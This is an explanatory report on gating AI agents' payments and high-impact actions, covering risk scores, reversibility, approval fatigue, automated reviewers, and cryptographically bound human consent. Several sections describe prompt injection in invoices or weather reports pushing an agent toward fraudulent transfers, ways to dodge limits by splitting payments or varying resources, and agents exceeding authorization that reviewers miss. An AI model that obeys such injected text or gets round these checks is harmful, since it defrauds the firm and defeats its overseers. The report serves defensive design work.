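*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) bases admission on a risk score from 0 to 100 that takes the agent's history into account. The score starts at a base value for the type of action, such as 35 for a payment, and rises with the sensitivity of the resource and with circumstances such as a request outside working hours. In the current version, more than ten requests of the same kind within a minute also add 20 points, three within five minutes add 15, and repeated denials over the past day add another 15. Under the default settings, the system approves scores up to 39, escalates those from 40 to 69 and denies the rest. After three denials within ten minutes, it blocks the agent completely for a cooldown period.

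In the main experiment, one agent sent 500 identical transfer requests, each with a base score of 35. An engine with the same scoring but no memory approved all 500. With memory, the system approved two, escalated eight and denied three, and the cooldown blocked the other 487. Fernandez gave every request the same timestamp so that they all counted as recent. The experiment shows what history adds, but not how often the system would stop a legitimate agent that has many invoices to pay.

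Fernandez also compared the system with Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. On its own, the engine allowed ten repeated requests, but it blocked those over the limit when the surrounding software supplied a running count. The firm can therefore keep Cedar and add a counter, as long as the gateway updates the counter and makes the decision in one step.

The protocol would not enforce the firm's daily limit, because it scores the type of action and the class of resource but ignores the amount. Three payments of €10 in quick succession raise the score as much as three of €4,000. If the agent waits long enough between payments, the repetition doesn't raise the score. In a demonstration with a live model, the protocol denied a legitimate $50 transfer to a savings account because that transfer was in the same class as an attacker's $9,999 transfer.

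#### What to count together

An early version of the protocol counted all of an agent's requests together. Eleven harmless reads of public data within a minute then raised the score of an unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, which changed the decision from escalation to denial. Fernandez corrected this by counting each combination of agent, action and resource separately. But an agent can avoid the repetition penalty by varying the resource. In a test of the earlier version, which already counted repeated patterns this way, ten near-identical requests to different resources all stayed at escalation.

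When each agent has its own allowance, the total also grows with the number of agents. With stricter settings and groups of up to five agents, Fernandez found that each agent received two approvals before the system intervened, so five agents received ten. The firm should therefore set a spending limit on the total for whatever it wants to protect. The rule above counts all agents' payments to a supplier together, and a second total for the whole account would catch payments spread across suppliers.

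#### The costs of stored state

Calculating a decision took less than a microsecond in Fernandez's tests, but reading and updating the history took far longer. Under heavy load, the system handled about 376,000 requests a second when it kept its records in the program's own memory. With Redis, a separate database that several machines can share, it handled about 2,300, or about 4,200 when the database operations were grouped. Even 2,300 requests a second is far more than the firm needs for invoices, but the lower speed with Redis could matter to a company whose agents make many small tool calls.

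Reliability is a bigger concern for the firm. If the gateway loses its totals when it restarts, the amount counted against every supplier's daily allowance goes back to zero, so the totals must survive a restart. If the database is unreachable, the attribute is missing and the forbid rule blocks all transfers. This is safe, but it makes the database as critical to paying suppliers as the gateway. The history is also a record of what Priya and her colleagues do, so the firm has to decide how long to keep it and who may read it.

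An attacker can also use the history of denials to stop the agent's work. In the demonstration with the live model, injected text in a weather report twice led the agent to attempt the $9,999 transfer. The system denied both attempts and then denied the legitimate $50 transfer. This third denial blocked all of the agent's work for five minutes. Injected text in a supplier's invoice could stop the purchasing agent in the same way, even without obtaining a payment. Blocking only transfers after repeated denials would limit the disruption, since the agent could still read and match invoices.

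## Deciding which actions need a person's consent

The firm's Cedar rules allow the payment of invoice 1182, but the firm also requires consent for any transfer above €1,000. Jiang gives no general list of high-impact actions and leaves the choice to each permission policy, so the firm has to set that threshold itself and decide which of the agent's other actions need consent. A policy may require consent because of the service, the action, the type of data, the amount, the target or the execution context. A good starting point is to ask what the firm could do if an action turned out to be a mistake.

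### Sorting actions by how the firm could recover

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how far somebody can undo them. One class covers actions that change nothing, such as reading a record. For decisions about consent, the other four reduce to three groups:

| Group | Test | Example at the firm | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | The agent or its user can restore the earlier state exactly | Changing the date on a draft order | Act, then tell the user |
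| Can be compensated for | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Booking a delivery that the firm can cancel for €25 | Ask, or act within a budget approved in advance |
| Cannot be undone | Recovery is impossible, or depends on other people or unlimited effort | Sending a confidential price list to a competitor | Ask every time |

Exact restoration requires that somebody saved the full earlier state, that the agent or its user already has the authority to put it back, and that nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also limits compensation, counting an action as irreversible if the only remedy costs too much.

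*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility first among five criteria for automating an action, ahead of the severity of a mistake. But a mistake that the firm can compensate for may still do serious harm in the meantime, so Waghmare and Sufi do not treat reversibility as a substitute for judging severity.

The firm cannot take these groups directly from the tools' own marks. MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as dealing with outside systems, but it has no mark for "can be compensated for". Waghmare and Sufi compared these marks with their own ratings of 481 tools and found that 118 differed, including 61 where the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask for consent. Their ratings are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, only 75 of 148 new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were stricter.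 Their classifier sensibly puts any tool it does not recognize in the strictest class.

Whether a rating is correct can depend on the setting. In the same study, unsaved text in a simple form field came back when the researchers reopened a closed tab in Chromium or Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers.

### Amount, disclosure, reach and presence

The firm cannot undo a transfer of €900 either, but it lets the agent make one without consent because the possible loss is small. In effect, the threshold is a budget approved in advance. As with the €10,000 limit, the agent could get around the threshold by splitting a payment, into five parts of €960 for example, so the firm also needs to keep a running total of payments made without consent.

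Sending data outside the organization deserves a stricter rule than most changes to data, because disclosure can't be undone. Once an agent has read something confidential, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks the user before any later action in the session that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded agent runs. It would have asked about the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could link to a specific action, compared with 18 for a rule based only on whether an action reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added nine prompts to the 1,895 from the read/write rule. All 11 extra detections came from treating visits to web pages as possible disclosures, since a web address can carry data out. Because the test used recorded runs, it couldn't measure how users would have answered the prompts.

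A small mistake can also become serious when it affects many people. If the agent enters one supplier's address incorrectly, Priya can correct it in a minute. The same error across 2,000 records could delay many payments before anyone notices, even though each record is easy to restore. The firm could let the agent edit single records without consent but require consent for bulk changes.

When the user is away, the agent has no one to ask for consent. The firm forbids unattended transfers altogether, but it could let the agent prepare other work overnight and hold it until morning. The user could also consent in advance to narrow, routine tasks, such as sending payment reminders to customers on a fixed list. An absent user also takes longer to notice a mistake, which may be harder to reverse by then.

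### An e-mail, a deleted file and a bank transfer

Sources disagree about how to classify a sent e-mail. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, grade communication with outsiders as "hard to reverse". Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberate disclosure as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems and gives sent e-mails as an example of something that may be irreversible. Reversibility depends largely on the content. A second e-mail can correct a wrong meeting time, but it cannot make a confidential price list secret again. Software can check the recipient more reliably than the content, so a firm could allow drafts and internal messages without consent but require it for attachments sent to outsiders.

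A deleted file with a backup appears to belong in the first group, but only if the backup is current and the agent's user can restore it. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the copy exists before the action runs. But in their tests on edited files, restoring the whole earlier version erased a colleague's later changes every time. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they were in a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. Restoring a file also does not reverse the consequences of the mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a release.

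Undoing a bank transfer usually means asking for the money back. In the EU, a payer generally cannot revoke a payment order once the bank has received it. *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025), from the French banking standards body CFONB, describes a recall as a request for a refund, which the recipient's bank may refuse. An instant transfer makes the money available in less than ten seconds, according to the European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*. Hsu and colleagues accordingly class moving funds as irreversible. The firm could have the gateway hold each admitted payment for an hour so that Priya has time to cancel it.

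### The cost of asking too often

If the firm asks for consent to every action, people will see many similar prompts and stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so actual attention may well be lower. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

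Hsu and colleagues do not count reflexive approval as human approval, so they classify an agent as working largely on its own if the records show that reviewers accept nearly everything without thought. They suggest occasionally inserting a harmless but incorrect action to measure how many reviewers catch it. The firm could test Priya's attention with an invoice for the wrong amount, which the gateway would never send to the bank.

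### Anthropic's comparison of people and an automated reviewer

Anthropic published the largest direct comparison in August 2026, when it made automated review the default on several plans of Claude Code, its programming agent. In this "auto mode", a language model checks proposed actions and blocks those that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan.

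Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users examine some decisions more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

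To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command did not run either way.

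The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. The testers also became less attentive as the prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

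Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Fewer interruptions also make its models more practical for long tasks. The experiment has a large sample and a clear outcome, but the testers had no project of their own to protect. The announcement doesn't give the share of safe commands that auto mode blocked in this test, which matters because a reviewer could score well by blocking too much.

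Anthropic offers supporting evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded, so the models themselves provided most of the protection.

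Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives less favorable figures. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. This is a serious weakness in a substitute for consent. A reviewer can stop a payment that Priya would not want, but its guess that she wants one is not her agreement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

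### A test with ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April 2026 on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. They used 128 prompts from four kinds of system administration work and judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

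The reviewer did not check file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and do not see the two as contradictory.

### Rules that users write in advance

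Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this approach with the alternatives in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went further than the user had asked.

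One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
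|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by users | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The written rules gave the weakest protection, although only the difference from prompting for every action remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. For private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions without affecting any required one.

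The automatic reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users then approved 46% of them. A good filter therefore does little if users approve actions too readily. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so user satisfaction is a poor indicator of safety.

The study used broad categories, and more specific rules might work better. For example, a user could allow messages to one known recipient and require a prompt before messaging anyone else. Mistakes in the study also had no real consequences. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

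### What current agents let users choose

For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. Twelve of the proposals reduce the user's effort, either by accepting rules in ordinary language or by predicting what the user would permit. Others offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", or let users write structured rules. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission.

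The commercial agents offered these choices in May and June 2026:

| Agent | What users could choose | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Whether to grant access to a folder | Users could not revoke that access within the app |
| ChatGPT chat mode | Approval or refusal of each action covered by a permission | Users could not approve actions in advance |
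| ChatGPT agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It opened Gmail there without the permission it needed elsewhere |
| Codex | Prompts or an optional automatic reviewer | The reviewer applied to every tool in the session |

Michael and Roesner found that these products tended to make users choose between frequent prompts and automatic decisions they could barely see or control. None offered a simple way to require consent only for irreversible actions or amounts above a limit. A firm that wants such a rule will probably have to enforce it at its own gateway.

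### One thousand actions, five of them harmful

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which five are harmful. The firm's rules mark 40 actions as needing consent, including four of the harmful ones. The table applies Anthropic's rates to three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Prompts | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that run | Safe actions the reviewer blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
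| A person approves every action | 1,000 | 0.68 | 4.32 | 0 |
| An automated reviewer checks every action | 0 | 4.45 | 0.55 | About 4 |
| The reviewer checks every action, and a person approves those marked for consent | At most 40 | 4.47 | 0.53 | About 4 |

The numbers are averages over many such batches. The person stops 5 × 13.6% = 0.68 harmful actions, while the reviewer stops 5 × 89% = 4.45 and blocks 0.4% of the 995 safe ones. When the two are combined, 0.44 harmful actions get past the reviewer and reach the person. Anthropic's testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so the person adds almost nothing to the number of harmful actions stopped.

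That conclusion depends heavily on the rates. If the person caught 59.6%, as in Yan's group that had to approve each action, the person and the reviewer together would stop about 4.7 of the five. If the reviewer missed 81.0%, as Ji and colleagues found, it would stop fewer than one of the five alone and about 2.9 with a person at Yan's rate. If the reviewer also blocked 31.9% of safe actions, as it did on the ambiguous tasks, it would stop about 317 safe actions and make the agent almost unusable.

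The tests measured different things, so combining their rates gives only a rough range. "Harmful" meant a clearly dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, an unrequested action in Yan's, and an action that went beyond an ambiguous authorization in the tests by Ji and colleagues. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were unrequested, while only one in 200 is harmful in this example, and people tend to overlook rare problems. Yan's participants also read short plain-language descriptions, whereas Anthropic's testers judged computer commands. Anthropic also changed its reviewer after the April test. None of the experiments involved accounts staff checking invoices, so the firm would have to plant its own errors to find out how many Priya catches.

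The firm can at least keep the number of prompts low. If Priya handles 20 payments above €1,000 in a five-day week, the gateway sends her about four approval requests a day. She has a reasonable chance of reading each one properly, which she would not have if the agent also needed her approval to open every invoice.

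## Asking for consent and binding it to the action

The firm's rules allow the payment of invoice 1182, but at €4,800 it also needs Priya's consent, which her login does not supply. The FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) explains that a service asking someone to confirm a transaction needs evidence that the person saw and agreed to that action, and must be able to verify this later. The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which are one way to provide such evidence.

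The gateway can ask for consent in five steps:

1. It holds the request and fixes the exact terms of the action.
2. It shows Priya the terms and their consequences.
3. It authenticates her through a channel that the purchasing agent cannot operate.
4. It records her answer together with the terms.
5. It lets the approval expire after one use or a short time.

### Fixing the terms

The gateway has to fix the terms of a request before asking Priya to approve it, because otherwise the agent could change them after she agrees. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe an operation by what it does, who may carry it out and how long the approval lasts. Software puts this description into a fixed form and computes a hash of it, and the person approves that hash. They warn that an ambiguous form can defeat the method even if the hash function is sound. For example, if one program writes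 4,800 as "4.800" and another reads the point as a decimal, Priya and the bank may understand the amount differently. Writing the amount in whole cents with a currency code avoids this.

The approval screen should use the same description. Gervais, the founder of a consulting firm, recommends in *What proof of human presence must mean* that the critical details come from the data that the executing service will enforce. The agent may explain why it recommends the payment, but its explanation cannot replace the payee and the amount.

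### Prompts that show commands

Many coding agents ask for approval by showing the command they are about to run. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness. Failures in user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide.

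In one case, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file. The consent prompt showed a dense line of code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The user had to work out from the code that it would change only one word. Short commands can be just as uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, and reading the prompt more carefully doesn't help because it doesn't show the script's effects.

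The reports come from people who noticed a problem and made it public, so they cannot show how often prompts fail, but they do show a fault that closer attention would not fix. Zhong and colleagues address it with a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed a list of the files the agent added, altered or deleted. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents found and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

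This approach can't hold back a payment that has already reached the bank or undo an agent's having read a password, so the user has to decide on those actions beforehand. A transfer is easier to describe than a script because its direct effect follows from the account, the amount and the payee.

### An experiment on showing consequences

Even a clear description of the next step can leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., November 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

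The Cumulative Consent Ledger is an interface that quotes the user's original restriction at the top. Below it are the file's history and the exact pending action, both taken from a trusted record of events rather than the agent's account. A sentence above the buttons connects the history to the action by stating that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the events that support this sentence. The interface does not call the action a violation, so the user has to judge whether it breaks the restriction.

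Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces on 80 volunteers, with 20 people assigned to each. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The third and fourth interfaces contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organization:

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median decision time |
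|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, original restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the reduction in harmful approvals came from supplying the facts. Participants approved 66 of 120 harmful requests with the short description, 39 with the log and 29 with the consequence interface. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the consequence interface reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it is unclear whether organizing the facts alone makes people safer. Comprehension was 5.1 points higher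 with the consequence interface, with an interval from 4.1 points lower to 14.8 higher. The speed advantage was clearer. Participants were 5.4 seconds faster, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

The consequence interface did not help when a violation depended on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests of this kind with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Half the requests they saw were harmful, and people who rarely see harmful requests may read less carefully.

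The participants always saw correct statements of the consequences, but a working system has to find the consequences itself. In a separate test, the software behind the interface detected 107 of 120 violations. When it blocked actions automatically, the number of attack runs in which one agent did harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when the software's summary is wrong. A confidently worded summary may discourage them from checking.

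### The approval screen for invoice 1182

The firm can apply these findings without building a full history of every file. In this draft, ordinary code at the gateway fills in each line, and the supplier's name and the dates are invented:

| Line | What Priya sees | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Pay €4,800.00 to Hallberg Paper? | The fixed terms of the request |
| Payee | Hallberg Paper, registered supplier 2071 | Supplier register |
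| Account | The full account number, unchanged since March 2025 | Supplier register and its change history |
| Invoice | 1182, for €4,800.00. The purchase order is also for €4,800.00 | Accounts system |
| Origin | The purchasing agent, after your message "Pay invoice 1182" at 14:05 | Verified request and signed message |
| What you cannot reverse | Once the bank accepts this transfer, the firm can ask for the money back, but the recipient's bank may refuse | Fixed text for bank transfers |
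| Time limit | Answer by 17:00. Your approval will last ten minutes and cover one payment | Permission policy |

The buttons read "Approve payment of €4,800.00", "Refuse" and "Send to a colleague". In the opinion article *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky recommends options like the last one so that a user with doubts can refer the decision to someone with different authority.

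The account's change history closes a gap in the earlier checks. Suppose the firm lets the purchasing agent edit individual supplier records. Text in an invoice could lead the agent to change an account number in the register and, later that day, request a payment to the "registered" account. Each action would pass its own check, but the account line on the screen would read "Changed today by the purchasing agent, using invoice 1182", which would give Priya a reason to call the supplier.

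At the 33 seconds that participants needed with the consequence interface, four approvals a day would take Priya a little over two minutes.

### A channel that the agent cannot operate

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* points out that a record of confirmation means nothing if the agent can press the button itself, even when the screen is correct. The article accepts a signed-in session for routine requests, but for riskier ones it recommends something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey device. The purchasing agent has a browser tool on Priya's computer, so an approval page in that browser would be a poor choice.

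#### A second device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets a user approve or refuse a request on another device. The gateway sends the authorization server an identifier for Priya and, optionally, a short message describing the request. The server contacts her phone, where she authenticates and then approves or refuses. The gateway gets the result by polling the server or waiting for a notification. If she approves, the result includes an access token.

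This shows that the authorization server authenticated Priya on a device it associates with her and received her approval. An agent confined to her computer cannot answer for her. But CIBA by itself does not require the token to contain the payee or the amount, and the short message is only text. The gateway should therefore send the payment's terms as a Rich Authorization Request and check that the resulting token contains them. An attacker who can start requests may also flood the phone with prompts until Priya accepts one. CIBA can reduce this risk with an optional code that the user must supply before a prompt reaches the phone.

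HARP, a small open-source project, takes a more direct approach. A phone displays the proposed action and signs a decision, while the enforcing component holds the action back. Messages may pass through a relay, which must not be able to read them.

#### Passkeys and hardware keys

A passkey is a secret key that a phone, computer or hardware security key uses for one service. The service sends a challenge, normally a random value, and the device signs it after the user touches the device, enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. For an approval, the gateway can compute the challenge from a random value and the hash of the payment's terms. A valid signature then shows that Priya's device approved this specific payment.

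The strength of this evidence depends on what the device checks. Gervais explains that WebAuthn, the web standard for passkeys, distinguishes a test of user presence from user verification. A touch is enough to pass the presence test, so anyone at Priya's desk could pass it. Verification involves a PIN, password or biometric check, but the result does not show which one the user chose. The gateway should require verification for payments.

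The company Tempo requires a fingerprint tap on a laptop for high-impact changes to its systems, because malware could otherwise approve them with credentials stored on the machine. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, the security company Hypr sends sensitive agent actions to a human supervisor, who approves them with a passkey.

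A fingerprint shows who approved the payment, but not what was on the screen or whether the person understood it. Most security keys have no display, so Priya reads the terms on her computer, and malware there could show €48 while the key signs a hash of the €4,800 payment. The IETF's *PSEA Token Profile* (2026), a draft format for evidence of approvals, ties the signed action to the executed one but leaves the link between the display and the signature out of scope. It is better to show the terms on a phone that the agent cannot control, although malware on the phone would create the same problem.

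Gervais cites EU payment rules that already tie consent to a specific amount and payee. The payer must be told both, and changing either cancels the authentication code. In Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard, the browser itself displays the payment details, so the merchant's page cannot show one amount and submit another.

#### Face checks and HAPS

According to Biometric Update, Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, argues that a passkey alone cannot show whether a person or an agent authorized an action. This objection is fair for a key that software can use without a physical act, but it applies much less to a hardware key that needs a touch and a PIN, provided the agent never learns the PIN and cannot relabel the request.

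iProov published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) in September 2026. Under this proposed protocol, as Biometric Update's *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* explains, a provider vouches that a person was present and gave approval, and ties that statement to a description of the action that software can read. The published package contains the rules, a partial reference implementation in the programming language Rust and test data for other developers. It does not prescribe a face check or any other particular proof, and each organization decides which actions need approval.

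The company's own service, which followed in October, does use faces. As iProov describes it, a policy engine holds the action while the service shows the action's details to a named approver. If the approver agrees and passes a check that a live person is in front of the camera, the service issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action. If the amount or destination then changes, the payment no longer matches the credential and the gateway blocks it.

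The credential shows that the provider recognized the approver and recorded agreement to specified terms. The firm still has to trust the provider's cameras, software and display. Gervais notes that an attacker may replay or inject a biometric sample unless the system protects the capture. A camera can also capture the face of someone who did not intend to approve anything, so the person should have to press a button as well. NIST's guidelines require a non-biometric alternative for authentication, and that alternative needs equally strong checks or attackers will use it to avoid the biometric check. iProov called HAPS experimental and asked for criticism and independent implementations, so the firm should not yet treat it as an established standard.

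### A custodian that performs only the approved operation

The mechanisms so far produce evidence of consent, but an agent that holds the bank credential could ignore the evidence and pay anyway. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), which Yu and colleagues propose, gives the credential to a separate custodian. In the example, the payment would proceed as follows:

1. The agent proposes the transfer. The custodian adds a random number that works once and expires within minutes.
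2. Priya's phone displays the transfer. When she approves, her passkey device signs a value computed from the random number and the terms, and the same action produces a key that helps to unlock the stored credential.
3. The phone sends the signature and the unlocking key to the custodian through an encrypted channel that the agent cannot read.
4. The custodian marks the random number as used, checks the expiry time, recomputes the value from the terms it received and verifies the signature.
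5. It unlocks the credential, makes the transfer and returns only the result to the agent.

The signed value is β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function, o is the operation, r is the random number and ‖ denotes concatenation. The label prevents someone from reusing the signature for another purpose. If the agent changes the amount from €4,800 to €9,800, o changes, β no longer matches, and the custodian refuses.

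SUDP therefore proves that an enrolled device approved the exact operation, and it keeps the credential away from the agent. Someone who steals the custodian's stored data cannot unlock the credential with that data alone. Yu and colleagues list seven security properties and prove six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting the secret from an attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires protected hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time a person takes to decide.

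The proof assumes that Priya's phone displays the complete terms accurately and that the custodian carries them out exactly. It does not show whether the payment is wise. The firm would also have to persuade the payments company to move its bank credential to a custodian and leave no copy with the agent.

### Signed payment mandates

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases that involve several companies. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed records. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items on particular terms. A payment mandate shows the provider of the payment credential, and where relevant the payment network and processor, that the agent may pay for that checkout. Both contain a hash of the merchant-signed checkout, so neither the agent nor the merchant can later change the terms without detection.

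In AP2, the agent assembles the mandates, but a "trusted surface" must show them to the user and obtain informed consent. No language model may handle this step. When the user is present, they approve the final checkout and payment. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's full response and signature, so the mandate's signature also covers the merchant's.

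The AP2 specification lets a verifier check a mandate by accepting a signature from the user's own credential or by relying on a list of trusted agent providers. In the second case, the merchant has only the provider's assurance that the user agreed, which is useful but weaker than a signature that only the user's device could make. AP2 also does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants, and it does not yet cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another.

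AP2 doesn't suit invoice 1182 well because Hallberg Paper sends ordinary invoices, not signed checkouts. The firm could use AP2 only if Hallberg adopted it too. Support may grow because Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance's work on specifications, according to Andrew Shikiar, who heads the alliance. Mastercard has contributed a compatible framework, Verifiable Intent. The alliance says Verifiable Intent combines the user's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record.

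### Recording the answer

The gateway should store Priya's answer with the version of the terms she saw. Tsipursky also recommends recording the agent, the limits on its authority and the person who decided. The record should include Priya's own signature where the mechanism provides one, because the gateway's signature alone would not prove that she approved.

The record does not need to include biometric data. Gervais notes that with a passkey, the device can check a fingerprint locally and send only the result.

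### When an approval ends

A consent request has two time limits, one for answering and one for using the answer. The first can be long because the action doesn't run while the request waits. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approval steps that can wait for months, and its sample code sets a limit of seven days. The facts may change in the meantime, so the gateway should repeat the policy check and refresh the screen before it accepts a delayed answer.

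The second limit should be short. Tsipursky suggests that a narrow permission lasting five minutes is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. The ten-minute limit on Priya's screen leaves some room for a slow connection. If the firm also holds each payment for an hour so that she can cancel it, the approval has to last through that hour.

An approval can become invalid before its time is up. Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed operations may outlive the approvals under which an agent prepared them, for instance when a contact changes while a message is in a queue. The firm can decide in advance which changes matter:

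| Change after Priya approves | Is the approval still valid? |
|---|---|
| The amount or currency changes, even to a lower amount | No |
| The payee or account changes, including through an update to the register | No |
| The supplier replaces invoice 1182 with a corrected version | No, even if the total is the same |
| Priya withdraws her approval or loses her authority over the account | No |
| Ten minutes pass, or the bank has already made the payment | No |
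| The payments agent rewrites the request in the bank's format | Yes, if the payee, account, amount, currency and invoice number are the same |
| The purchasing agent rewords its explanation | Yes |

A lower amount cancels the approval because the agent could otherwise pay €4,000 now and use the same consent for another €800 later. Exact matching is also easier to check than a rule about which differences are harmless.

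### Standing consent

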